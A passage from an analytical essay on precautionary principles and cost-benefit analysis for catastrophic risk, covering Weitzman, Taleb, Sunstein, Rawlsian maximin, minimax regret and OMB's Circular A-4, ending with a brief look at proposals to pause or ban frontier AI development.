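The examples so far have had a single worst outcome, but most real dangers have a range of bad outcomes, and expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the damage rises. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead of tenfold, the total would be only about $111 million.

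In a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman argued that the expected loss from global warming could be unlimited for a similar reason. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, has four steps:

1. Scientists have limited evidence about how much the planet will warm, so they should give extreme warming a higher probability than a bell curve would.
2. Extreme warming could reduce people's consumption to almost nothing.
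3. In the formulas economists commonly use for well-being, each lost dollar matters more as a person gets poorer, and there is no upper limit to how much it can matter.
4. The probability of extreme warming falls too slowly to offset this, so people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to protect the future.

The third step does much of the work. In the 2023 circular, OMB suggested a formula of this type for measuring how much people dislike risk. If a person has a chance *p* of keeping only a share *a* of her income, the certain loss she would accept to avoid that chance is

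1 − [p × a^(1 − ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1 − ε))

Here ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as she gets richer, and OMB's default is 1.4. The table shows the formula's results for a 1 percent chance of disaster.

| Share of income left after the disaster | Expected loss of income | Certain loss she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 29% |
| 0.0001% | 1.0% | 96% |

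The expected loss of income is about the same in each row, but in the last row she would give up nearly everything to avoid a 1 percent risk.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and losing all consumption must be infinitely bad. Someone who believed the second condition would spend almost everything she had to deflect an asteroid with only a minute chance of hitting the Earth, and nobody does. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his own climate model. It produced a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose very steeply with temperature, and governments failed to respond. He expected governments to learn about the climate's sensitivity and the damage in time to cut emissions.

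Nordhaus's criticism of the infinite result is convincing, and Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending either. He knew that an analyst could avoid the infinity by capping the worst possible loss, but he worried that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap and on the shape of the tail, which nobody can observe.

The dollar example shows why Nordhaus's reply doesn't resolve this concern. If the worst possible loss is $110 quadrillion, the series stops after nine steps and the expected loss is $900 million. If the probability falls only fivefold at each step, the expected loss under the same cap is about $51 billion. To tell the two cases apart, scientists would need good evidence about events that have never happened.

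### Taleb's argument about ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, rejects averaging for some risks. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), he and four co-authors discuss "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't place another bet to win it back. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year, society has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century of it, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no benefit can justify a repeated risk of global ruin, however small the risk is each time.

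They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They think ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear power on a limited scale, because the damage from an accident would stay local. But they would restrict genetically modified crops, which they believe could cause ecological harm across the planet.

The arithmetic is correct and is a good reason not to judge each year's risk separately, but it doesn't show that expected value fails. Ruin destroys the benefits of all later years, and an analyst who counts them as part of the loss will already treat ruin as far worse than a temporary setback. The argument also depends on the risk staying at about the same level. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every decade, the total chance of ruin is only about 2 percent, however long the activity lasts.

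Their rule has a further problem when every option carries some risk of ruin. Restricting one technology might leave people less able to cope with a pandemic or an asteroid. Someone who refuses to weigh a small chance of ruin against a larger one then has a principle that forbids every option, as Sunstein's regulator does. The mathematics also can't show whether a modified crop could cause global ruin, which is a question for biologists.

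### The rules for American agencies

OMB (2003) issued the original Circular A-4 in September of that year. It told agencies to analyse their rules at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, and suggested another calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations. For benefits that an agency can't quantify, it recommended a form of break-even analysis. It also told agencies to focus on effects within the United States and to report effects on other countries separately.

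When OMB proposed a revision in 2023, LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, asked it to extend the analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future. Phillips-Robins had proposed a similar amendment the year before. The final circular's instructions on uncertainty set no separate rule for catastrophes, but several affected how an agency would analyse one. OMB told agencies not to leave out an effect just because their estimate of it was highly uncertain. If they could not judge how likely different scenarios were, they could present the scenarios without probabilities. OMB considered worst-case analysis of limited use because it leaves out the other possible outcomes.

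The revised instructions could also increase the estimated value of protection against disasters. OMB noted that a measure is worth more than its average effect if it helps most when other things are going badly, with pandemic preparedness as a possible example. It also allowed agencies to count option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision recommended a global point of view and applied to proposed rules from March 2024.

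The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which President Trump signed on 31 January, directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, and its list of memoranda up to June 2026 contains no later replacement. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on discount rates for federal programmes.

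An agency can still value a small chance of catastrophe under the 2003 rules, but it will usually get a lower figure if the danger is global or far in the future. The executive order adds a limit that applies regardless of benefits. Unless the law forbids it, an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten to repeal and offset the new regulation's cost with the savings from repealing them. Unless an exemption applies, such as the one for national security, an agency requiring a $20 billion precaution would have to find $20 billion of savings in existing rules, even if the precaution were worth $110 billion.

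## Narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein accepts cost-benefit analysis for most regulation but thinks officials need extra guidance for irreversible harms and harms on a huge scale. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed a principle for each. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when it would be a catastrophe. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) developed the second idea, mostly through the example of climate change.

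Irreversible and catastrophic harms often overlap, but some harms are only one or the other. The extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible but hardly a catastrophe, and an economic depression can be catastrophic even though economies recover.

### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody gets time back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never recover the afternoon. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil in those years. A principle that covered such losses would cover everything, so Sunstein identifies two narrower meanings.

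In one sense, drawn from environmental ethics, a harm is irreversible when what is lost is different in kind from anything that might replace it, as when a species dies out. Sunstein means that money or another species would not make up for the loss, not that a species is infinitely valuable. This fits how many people feel about extinction, but as Sunstein acknowledges, a regulator cannot use it to work out how much to spend on preventing extinction.

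The other meaning comes from economics and is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would lose money today, because extraction could become cheaper. Similarly, regulators who are unsure about an irreversible loss can pay to keep the option of preventing it. Sunstein thinks this meaning best fits climate change.

Sunstein finds traces of the same idea in American law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency has to describe the resources that a project would permanently use up, and courts have required the agency to study the environmental effects before committing those resources.

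### Paying to wait

Suppose a city wants to drain a marsh and build a harbour worth $100 million. There is a 40 percent chance that the marsh protects the city from floods, in which case losing it would cost $150 million. Otherwise the marsh is worth nothing to the city. Nobody can restore it after draining. A five-year study would settle the question, and the study and the delay together would cost $10 million. The city has three options:

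- Drain now: $100 million − 0.4 × $150 million = $40 million
- Never drain: $0
- Wait, then drain only if the marsh gives no protection: 0.6 × $100 million − $10 million = $50 million

If the city had to make a final decision today, it should drain the marsh. But waiting for the study might let it avoid a mistake. There is a 40 percent chance that the marsh gives protection, in which case draining it would cost the city $50 million more than the harbour is worth. Avoiding that mistake is worth 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million, which is the option value. The city should wait only if waiting costs less than that.

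With these costs, waiting is the best choice for any chance between 20 and 90 percent. The city would therefore not need to know that the chance is exactly 40 percent, and the method can work under bounded uncertainty. But waiting is worthless if the study cannot settle the question, or if the city would drain the marsh whatever the study found.

The regulator also needs some idea of the stakes and the costs of delay. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, concedes that agencies often can't calculate the costs and benefits of delay because they lack the information they would be waiting for. This seriously limits the principle, which is meant for regulators who know little about the harm.

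### When the precaution is irreversible too

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the principle as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. This fits the marsh, because leaving it alone preserves it. It fits climate change poorly, because countries that carry on as before keep adding greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Those countries have to change what they are doing to keep their options open, which Sunstein calls "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

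However, governments may not be able to recover money spent on cutting emissions either. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of severe warming, which would do $500 billion of damage that emissions cuts could prevent. If the warming is not severe, the cuts bring no benefit. Governments can make a first round of cuts now for $40 billion. They would then need a second round, costing $200 billion, to prevent the damage, but they could wait to decide on it until they know whether the warming is severe. If they delay both rounds, the cuts could prevent at most $300 billion of the damage.

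| Strategy | Calculation (billions) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to both rounds now | 0.2 × $500 − $240 | −$140 billion |
| Make the first round, learn, then decide on the second | 0.2 × ($500 − $200) − $40 | $20 billion |
| Learn, then decide on both rounds | 0.2 × ($300 − $240) | $12 billion |

Acting first is the best strategy here, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the $40 billion will be wasted. But waiting also has option value, because governments that have not spent the $40 billion can still decide not to. If cuts after a delay could prevent $400 billion of the damage, waiting would be worth $32 billion and would be the better choice. The two strategies are equally good when late cuts can prevent $340 billion of the damage.

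The principle therefore can't settle whether to act first or wait. That depends on how much damage a delay would make unavoidable, and economists have disagreed about that. Sunstein cites a 2000 book in which William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer called the net loss from a ten-year delay in cutting emissions "trivially small". By 2008 Sunstein thought that fewer people each year wanted research to come first, though many reasonable people still preferred to start with modest cuts and increase them as they learned more. He concluded only that it "might be best" to take precautions now.

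Forgone benefits can also be lost for good. If regulators hold back a genetically modified crop for ten years while they study its ecological effects, children who go hungry in the meantime may suffer permanent harm. Both approval and delay could then cause irreversible harm, and a regulator who looked only at the ecological risk would repeat the error that Sunstein finds in strong precaution.

### Why catastrophes might need their own principle

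The first of Sunstein's three reasons for a separate principle on catastrophic harm is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. This is compatible with his claim that people overreact to vivid worst cases, since in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* he treats panic and utter neglect as opposite errors to which people are prone. Someone may panic about a terrorist attack she has seen on television and never think about an asteroid. But because the theory allows for both errors, somebody has to estimate a particular danger to tell which one people are making about it.

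His second reason is political. Precautions against a distant disaster cost money immediately, but most of the benefits arrive after today's politicians have left office, which gives them a motive to delay. This is a plausible account of climate policy, but politicians can evidently act against a slow-moving danger when the cost is low enough. According to a review of the book in City Journal, the United States joined the treaty to protect the ozone layer under Ronald Reagan. The necessary technology was readily available, and advocates had convinced Americans that the benefits, at home and abroad, far exceeded the costs. Americans did not believe this about the Kyoto treaty.

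The political argument is also weaker for dangers that frighten voters now. A politician may gain from spending too much on protection against terrorism, because voters can see that she is doing something. The argument works best as a reason to distrust delay on problems that develop slowly. Sunstein leaves it out of the abstract of *Irreversible and Catastrophic*.

The third reason is that some catastrophes involve uncertainty rather than risk, so officials may have no probabilities to work with.

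### From expected value to the worst case

These reasons support precautions of very different strengths, and Sunstein's principle has several versions to match. An invented climate example shows what each version adds. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that warming will cause floods, heat and failed harvests that cut the world's income by 40 percent. Suppose also that a programme of emissions cuts would remove the danger.

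In the mildest version, officials count the expected loss from the catastrophe even though it is unlikely. That loss is 0.02 × 40 percent, or 0.8 percent of income, and the world should be willing to pay that much for the programme. An official who planned only for the most likely outcome would pay nothing.

A somewhat stronger version also counts the harm caused by people's reactions to a catastrophe, which researchers call social amplification. The failed harvests might lead to mass migration, a collapse in trade or a war. If these effects took away another 10 percent of income, the expected loss would rise to 1 percent. Social amplification is one reason a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once may be worse than 100,000 scattered deaths. But officials can easily inflate estimates of it, since nobody can measure the panic that would follow an event that has never happened.

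The next version adds a margin for insurance. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires, because losing a house would be hard to bear. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein had considered whether "regulatory insurance" could justify precaution in general and decided it could not, because every option carries risks. The idea is more promising for catastrophes alone, since most options don't carry a risk of one.

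Sunstein's comparison with insurance doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but the formula in OMB's 2023 circular is one way to calculate it. With OMB's default setting, a society facing a 2 percent chance of losing half its income would give up about 1.6 percent of its income to avoid that risk, compared with an expected loss of 1 percent. If the disaster would take only a tenth of its income, the society would pay just 7 percent more than the expected loss. The formula therefore supports a large margin only for the very largest losses.

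The most aggressive version is maximin, which applies when officials have no probability to use. In the climate example, they would accept any cost below half of the world's income, because people would still be better off after paying it than after the disaster.

| Version | What the regulator counts | Most the world should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Direct damage, weighted by its probability | 0.8% of income |
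| Social amplification | Harm from people's reactions as well | 1.0% of income |
| Insurance | An extra margin for a very large loss | About 1.6% of income |
| Maximin | The worst outcome, whatever its probability | Just under 50% of income |

Supporting the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle could therefore mean almost anything from a modest adjustment to an economic upheaval. Sunstein seems to have become less enthusiastic about the strongest version. In *Laws of Fear* he stressed the importance of maximin for extremely bad outcomes, but in his 2024 article he warns of serious problems when avoiding the worst case is very costly, eliminates large benefits or creates new dangers of unknown probability.

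### Cost-benefit analysis under another name

A competent cost-benefit analyst would already follow the mildest version of the catastrophe principle, weighting the disaster by its probability and including social amplification because it is part of the damage. Even the insurance margin fits within cost-benefit analysis, as OMB's formula shows, and only maximin clearly departs from the method.

The same is true of the irreversible-harm principle. In the marsh example, waiting has the highest expected value once the analyst takes into account that the city can decide later. An analyst who compared only "drain now" with "never drain" would have made a mistake by her own standards.

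The milder versions are still useful if officials tend to make such mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do, since some of the government's climate models left out extreme warming. A reminder to look for catastrophes would have helped. But if Sunstein is right about probability neglect, the reminder could also backfire, because officials who concentrate on a vivid worst case may stop thinking about its likelihood, so it is safest with people who will go on to do a cost-benefit calculation.

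### What counts as a catastrophe

Sunstein applies the principle to climate change, avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism. A flu pandemic could kill millions of people, while the loss of most endangered species would kill nobody, so "catastrophic" covers harms of very different sizes. Whether a harm is catastrophic also depends on the group considered. A chemical leak that killed half the people in a small town would be a catastrophe for the town, but the country would survive it.

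This vagueness matters little in the milder versions, because expected value works for a loss of any size and the insurance margin grows gradually with the size of the loss. It matters most with maximin, the most demanding version. Suppose officials must weigh probabilities for a disaster that would kill 90,000 people but may ignore them for one that would kill 100,000. A small change in the estimated death toll could then justify far more spending, and anyone who wanted a costly precaution would have a reason to argue for the higher estimate.

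### When action and inaction could both be catastrophic

As vice president, Dick Cheney argued that if there was even a 1 percent chance of a terrorist catastrophe, the government should respond as though it were certain. Sunstein pointed out that Cheney seemed to endorse the same precautionary principle as environmentalists, though Cheney did not apply it to climate change.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile country will give terrorists a nuclear weapon. It could prevent this by invading, but an invasion has a 3 percent chance of starting a war that would kill as many people as the nuclear attack. Under Cheney's rule, the government must treat both disasters as certain, so it can neither invade nor hold back. This is the paralysis argument on a larger scale. Under the expected-value version, the government should not invade, because the war is three times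 as likely as the attack. Adding a margin for insurance doesn't change the answer, since the margin applies to both disasters.

The government could reach this decision without exact figures. If it knew only that the chance of an attack was below 1 percent and the chance of a war was between 2 and 10 percent, invading would still be the more dangerous choice. But if it knew nothing about either probability, maximin would not help, because the worst outcomes are equally bad.

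## Choosing by the worst case when probabilities are unknown

A regulator may know how bad a disaster would be but have no idea how likely it is. The regulator can still use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because it depends only on how bad the outcomes would be.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). If you choose option A, someone will either give you $100 or shoot you. If you choose option B, you will get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome, a slap on the wrist, is better than being shot.

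Most people would agree if they knew nothing about the odds. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if the $100 were almost certain. If the chance of the bullet is 1 in 10 million and a life is valued at $13.7 million, the risk costs about $1.37, much less than the $100.

Maximin is appealing partly because it doesn't require people to make up probabilities. Under an older rule, the Principle of Insufficient Reason, someone who knows nothing about the probabilities treats every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since a person with no evidence has no more reason to believe the outcomes are equally likely than to believe anything else. The probabilities also depend on how the person lists the outcomes. Listing them as "shot" and "not shot" makes the chance of being shot one half, but listing them as "shot in the arm", "shot in the leg" and "not shot" makes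 it two thirds.

### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argues that they would protect equal liberties first, and then allow inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. He says a person would choose the same principles if his enemy were going to assign him his place.

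An enemy is a good reason to prepare for the worst, but the people Rawls imagines don't have one, and neither does a regulator studying a new chemical. Rawls accepts that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Adapting the work of the economist William Fellner, he gives three conditions that make it plausible:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
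3. The other options could lead to outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. Rawls uses a choice between two gambles to show what can go wrong otherwise. One pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin favours the second gamble for every *n*, because 1/*n* is always more than 0. When *n* is 2, that seems reasonable. When *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a chance of a million for a guarantee of at least a millionth, and Rawls agrees that this is irrational. His second condition excludes this case for anyone who would like the million.

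### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Gardiner turned these conditions into what he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, people should take precautions against the worst case when the conditions hold. He added a fourth condition, that the threats must be realistic. Without it, a regulator would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine.

Sunstein finds this puzzling, because someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgment about its probability. But a regulator might be able to rule out fantasies without knowing how likely the remaining outcomes are. For example, she could reject the claim that a pesticide turns people into wolves and still have no idea how likely it is to cause cancer.

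Gardiner thinks his principle fits climate change because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. He makes a similar case for genetically modified crops, and offers insurance as an everyday example. Insurance is an odd choice, because insurers know the odds from records of past losses and use them to set prices. Thalos disputes the whole approach in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), arguing that several precautionary practices used in navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle.

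The condition about gains is the most problematic. Sunstein thinks it implausible that governments could care "very little" about the cost of eliminating the worst climate risks, because that cost would probably include much more expensive energy, unemployment and poverty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, from a 2013 article by Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A government could then care a great deal about cheap energy and still refuse to risk a catastrophe for it. This reading supports precaution only if the precaution can't itself lead to an equally unacceptable outcome.

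### Whether the rule is trivial

Sunstein weighs four objections to maximin. The first, which he considers the weakest, is that the principle is trivial. If a government can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, it should obviously do so, and nobody needs a special principle to see why. Gardiner's conditions come close to limiting maximin to cases like this.

Sunstein largely accepts the objection. He says that precautions in real disputes impose costs and risks, so the question is whether to follow maximin when it is expensive. Anyone who would still follow it has to give up the condition about gains.

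The objection is more serious for Gardiner's principle than its place on Sunstein's list suggests. People who oppose a precaution usually care about what it would cost, so they can say the principle doesn't apply. Gardiner's principle still has some use against someone who rejects a cheap precaution because nobody has shown that the disaster is likely, but the weak precautionary principle is already enough to answer that argument.

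### Infinite risk aversion

In the 1970s, several economists objected that people would choose Rawls's rule only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Richard Musgrave argued that anyone less cautious might accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of much larger gains. John Harsanyi, who had used an idea like the original position before Rawls did, argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that the idea is useful only with a satisfactory decision rule. He thought Rawls had chosen the wrong rule and preferred maximizing average well-being.

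Maximin implies infinite risk aversion, and OMB's formula shows how extreme that is. At OMB's default value of ε, the formula's measure of risk aversion, a society would give up about 1.6 percent of its income to remove a 2 percent chance of losing half of it. If ε were 10, it would give up about 24 percent. Under maximin it would give up almost 50 percent, which the formula approaches only as ε grows without limit.

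Sunstein replies that this calculation needs a probability, and maximin is meant for people who don't have one. He concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knows that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, unqualified maximin could require her to eliminate that risk at enormous cost.

Sunstein's reply defeats the objection as the economists stated it, but a similar objection can be made without probabilities. In Rawls's example, a person who gives up a chance of a million units for a guaranteed millionth of a unit is absurdly cautious, even though she doesn't know the odds. Rawls's second condition is a better answer than Sunstein's because it stops the rule from applying to her.

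People who do have probabilities can be very cautious without following maximin. In an example from *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019), a student values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1, and failure in either career at 0. Music school gives her a 10 percent chance of success and law school 99 percent.

- By expected value, music school is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and law school is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.
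- If she is cautious and squares the chance of success, music school is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and law school is worth 0.9801.

The cautious student would choose law even if musical success were worth 90, but not if it were worth 100. She gives extra weight to the worse outcome but still considers the better one. Buchak argues that a government that doesn't know how cautious other people are should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Buchak would therefore accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

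Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does. If she is right, Sunstein's reply leaves maximin without its best support. But a regulator who has no probabilities at all can't use her method.

### Whether uncertainty exists

The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist because, as Milton Friedman argued, people act as if every event had a probability. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley called Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty "sterile". They held that probability is only a degree of belief, and that a person always has one.

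Sunstein argues that people can face uncertainty even though, as he agrees, an observer can work out probabilities from their choices. An observer could do the same with his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but the dogs may still face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 balls in unknown proportions, where you win $1,000 if you pick a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you pick a green one. Your decision reveals nothing about what is in the urn.

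Choices don't always imply consistent probabilities either. Suppose a woman can bet on this urn or on another that she knows contains 125 balls of each colour. She prefers the known urn whether blue or green wins. Her choices imply that drawing blue from the unknown urn is less than 50% likely and that drawing green is too, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. Friedman's supporters can call her irrational, but they can't say she acts as if she had assigned a probability to each colour.

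Sunstein is right that people often lack the evidence to calculate a probability. But Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in, have a better argument than the one he answers. A regulator has to decide, so she should ask how likely the disaster would have to be for her choice to make sense, as in a break-even analysis.

Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's answer that we can always get someone to state a probability, but it may not be rational to act on it. A political scientist could be persuaded to estimate the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on that estimate. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it isn't a reason to use maximin instead.

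### How often regulators know nothing

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put a probability between, say, 1 and 5 percent, and then break-even analysis may be enough. He replies only that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. A new technology or the early stage of a pandemic may be one.

This leaves maximin relevant in only a few cases. Climate change, Gardiner's main example, may not be one of them, since Sunstein suggests that regulators might be able to put the chance of a catastrophe between 2 and 30 percent.

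### What a regulator gives up by following maximin

Even when nobody knows the odds, the size of the possible gains and losses matters. Sunstein compares an option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5 to one with a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad.

If the numbers are dollars, someone who follows maximin gives up a possible $5 to avoid losing $6 instead of $5, which seems too cautious. Maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. The economist David Kelsey pointed out that "large" and "small" mean nothing to someone who can only rank outcomes from best to worst. Sunstein replies that regulators can usually say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

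Sunstein also imagines a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, because the worst result of a ban is zero, which is better than a $10 million loss. Sunstein would consider allowing the technology, since a loss of $10 million may not matter much compared with a possible gain of $2 billion.

His other main example is a society that faces many hazards. Some could be catastrophic, but nobody can say how likely they are. An equal number would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, and have known probabilities between 1 and 90 percent. The society can remove any hazard, but doing so is expensive. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad harm that has a 90 percent chance of happening.

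Suppose there are 20 hazards of each type, removing any one costs $5 billion, and the society has $100 billion. Under maximin, it spends the whole budget on removing the 20 possible catastrophes. If one of the other hazards has a 90 percent chance of killing 50,000 people, the society accepts 45,000 expected deaths that it could have prevented for $5 billion. With only $95 billion, it could remove 19 of the catastrophes, but if each of the 20 would kill everybody, its worst case would be the same as if it had spent nothing.

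This is a strong argument against following maximin everywhere, but it doesn't refute Gardiner's principle, because a society that risks 45,000 deaths cares about what it is giving up.

Sunstein concludes that a regulator should compare how much worse the worst case is with what she would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and precaution costs little. He finds indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people would distribute goods. Most participants wanted to maximize average well-being as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. This shows that people want protection from very bad outcomes but don't care only about the worst one. As Sunstein says of similar evidence, however, we may learn little from people's intuitions about what is rational.

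### Minimax regret

Someone who follows minimax regret also does without probabilities, but she counts missed gains. For each option and each way the world might turn out, she works out her regret, which is how much better she could have done by choosing differently. Then she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Rush Stewart (2025) counts both this rule and maximin as conservative, but the two can lead to different choices.

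They disagree about Sunstein's two options, if we assume that the same circumstances would make either option go well or badly.

| Option | Payoff if things go well | Payoff if things go badly | Regret if things go well | Regret if things go badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 15 | −6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret selects the second option. If that option's worst outcome were −60, its largest regret would be 55 and the rule would select the first option. The result therefore depends on both parts of Sunstein's comparison.

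The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake to show that the two rules can also differ on what counts as precaution. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

- Adding the chemical could at worst lead to −17, because the lake might die anyway. Its largest regret is 5, for harming the animals without helping the lake.
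- Doing nothing could at worst lead to −12. Its largest regret is 7, for losing a lake that the chemical would have saved.

Maximin favours doing nothing, and minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people would otherwise miss.

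Minimax regret has a serious flaw: adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose a third option pays −20 if things go well and 3 if they go badly. Its largest regret is 35, so the rule rejects it. But it pays the most of the three when things go badly, which raises the largest regret of the first option to 8 and that of the second to 9. The rule now favours the first option instead of the second, though the payoffs of both are unchanged.

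### The probabilities behind each choice

The Bayesian can now ask how likely the bad outcome must be for each choice to make sense. If *p* is the chance that things go badly, the first of Sunstein's options has the higher expected value when

10(1 − p) − 5p > 15(1 − p) − 6p

which means that *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. A regulator who follows maximin here is acting as if things will very probably go badly. If she squared the chance of a good outcome, as Buchak's cautious student does, she would choose the first option whenever *p* was above about 59 percent.

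Minimax regret involves a hidden probability too. When there are two options and two ways the world could turn out, it always gives the same answer as assuming the two outcomes are equally likely, an assumption Sunstein rejected as arbitrary.

Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) suggests that agencies consider methods such as α-maxmin, along with any guidance in the law they are applying, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety. In its simplest form, α-maxmin takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The regulator sets the weight on the worst case, and she would choose the first of Sunstein's options only if she set that weight above 5/6. The weight has the same effect as a probability, even if she does not call it one.

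The same problem affects Sunstein's own comparison as soon as a regulator makes it precise. If she decides that avoiding one point of loss in the worst case is worth giving up three points of gain in the best case, she will choose as if the worst case had a 75 percent chance. The comparison is still useful because she may know the stakes much better than the odds, and she can check her answer against the implied probability. If she is confident that the true chance is below 30 percent, she should choose the second option.

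Sunstein doesn't think any simple rule is adequate for the hardest cases, and he describes his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that we may take too many precautions ("well, so be it") and writes that these measures would help us sleep better at night.

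This remark is surprising because he warns in the same article that precautions can do harm. It fits the rest of his argument only if the protective measures cost little compared with the catastrophe and don't risk causing another one.

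## Whether calls to slow AI rest on neglected probabilities

Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have called for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Proposals to slow AI range from short waiting periods between models to a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. Many supporters say that AI could kill everyone. That worst case is so vivid that an opponent could accuse them of probability neglect. The accusation is fair only if the catastrophe is very unlikely, or if the supporters never considered how likely it is.

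### What the main proposals ask for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, wrote that such systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" but did not say how likely the harm was. It wanted developers to be confident in a system before going ahead, and more confident the larger the system's potential effects. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Sachs's version of precaution does.

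The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction". This applies the strong precautionary principle to a single technology, and the argument starts from what could happen.

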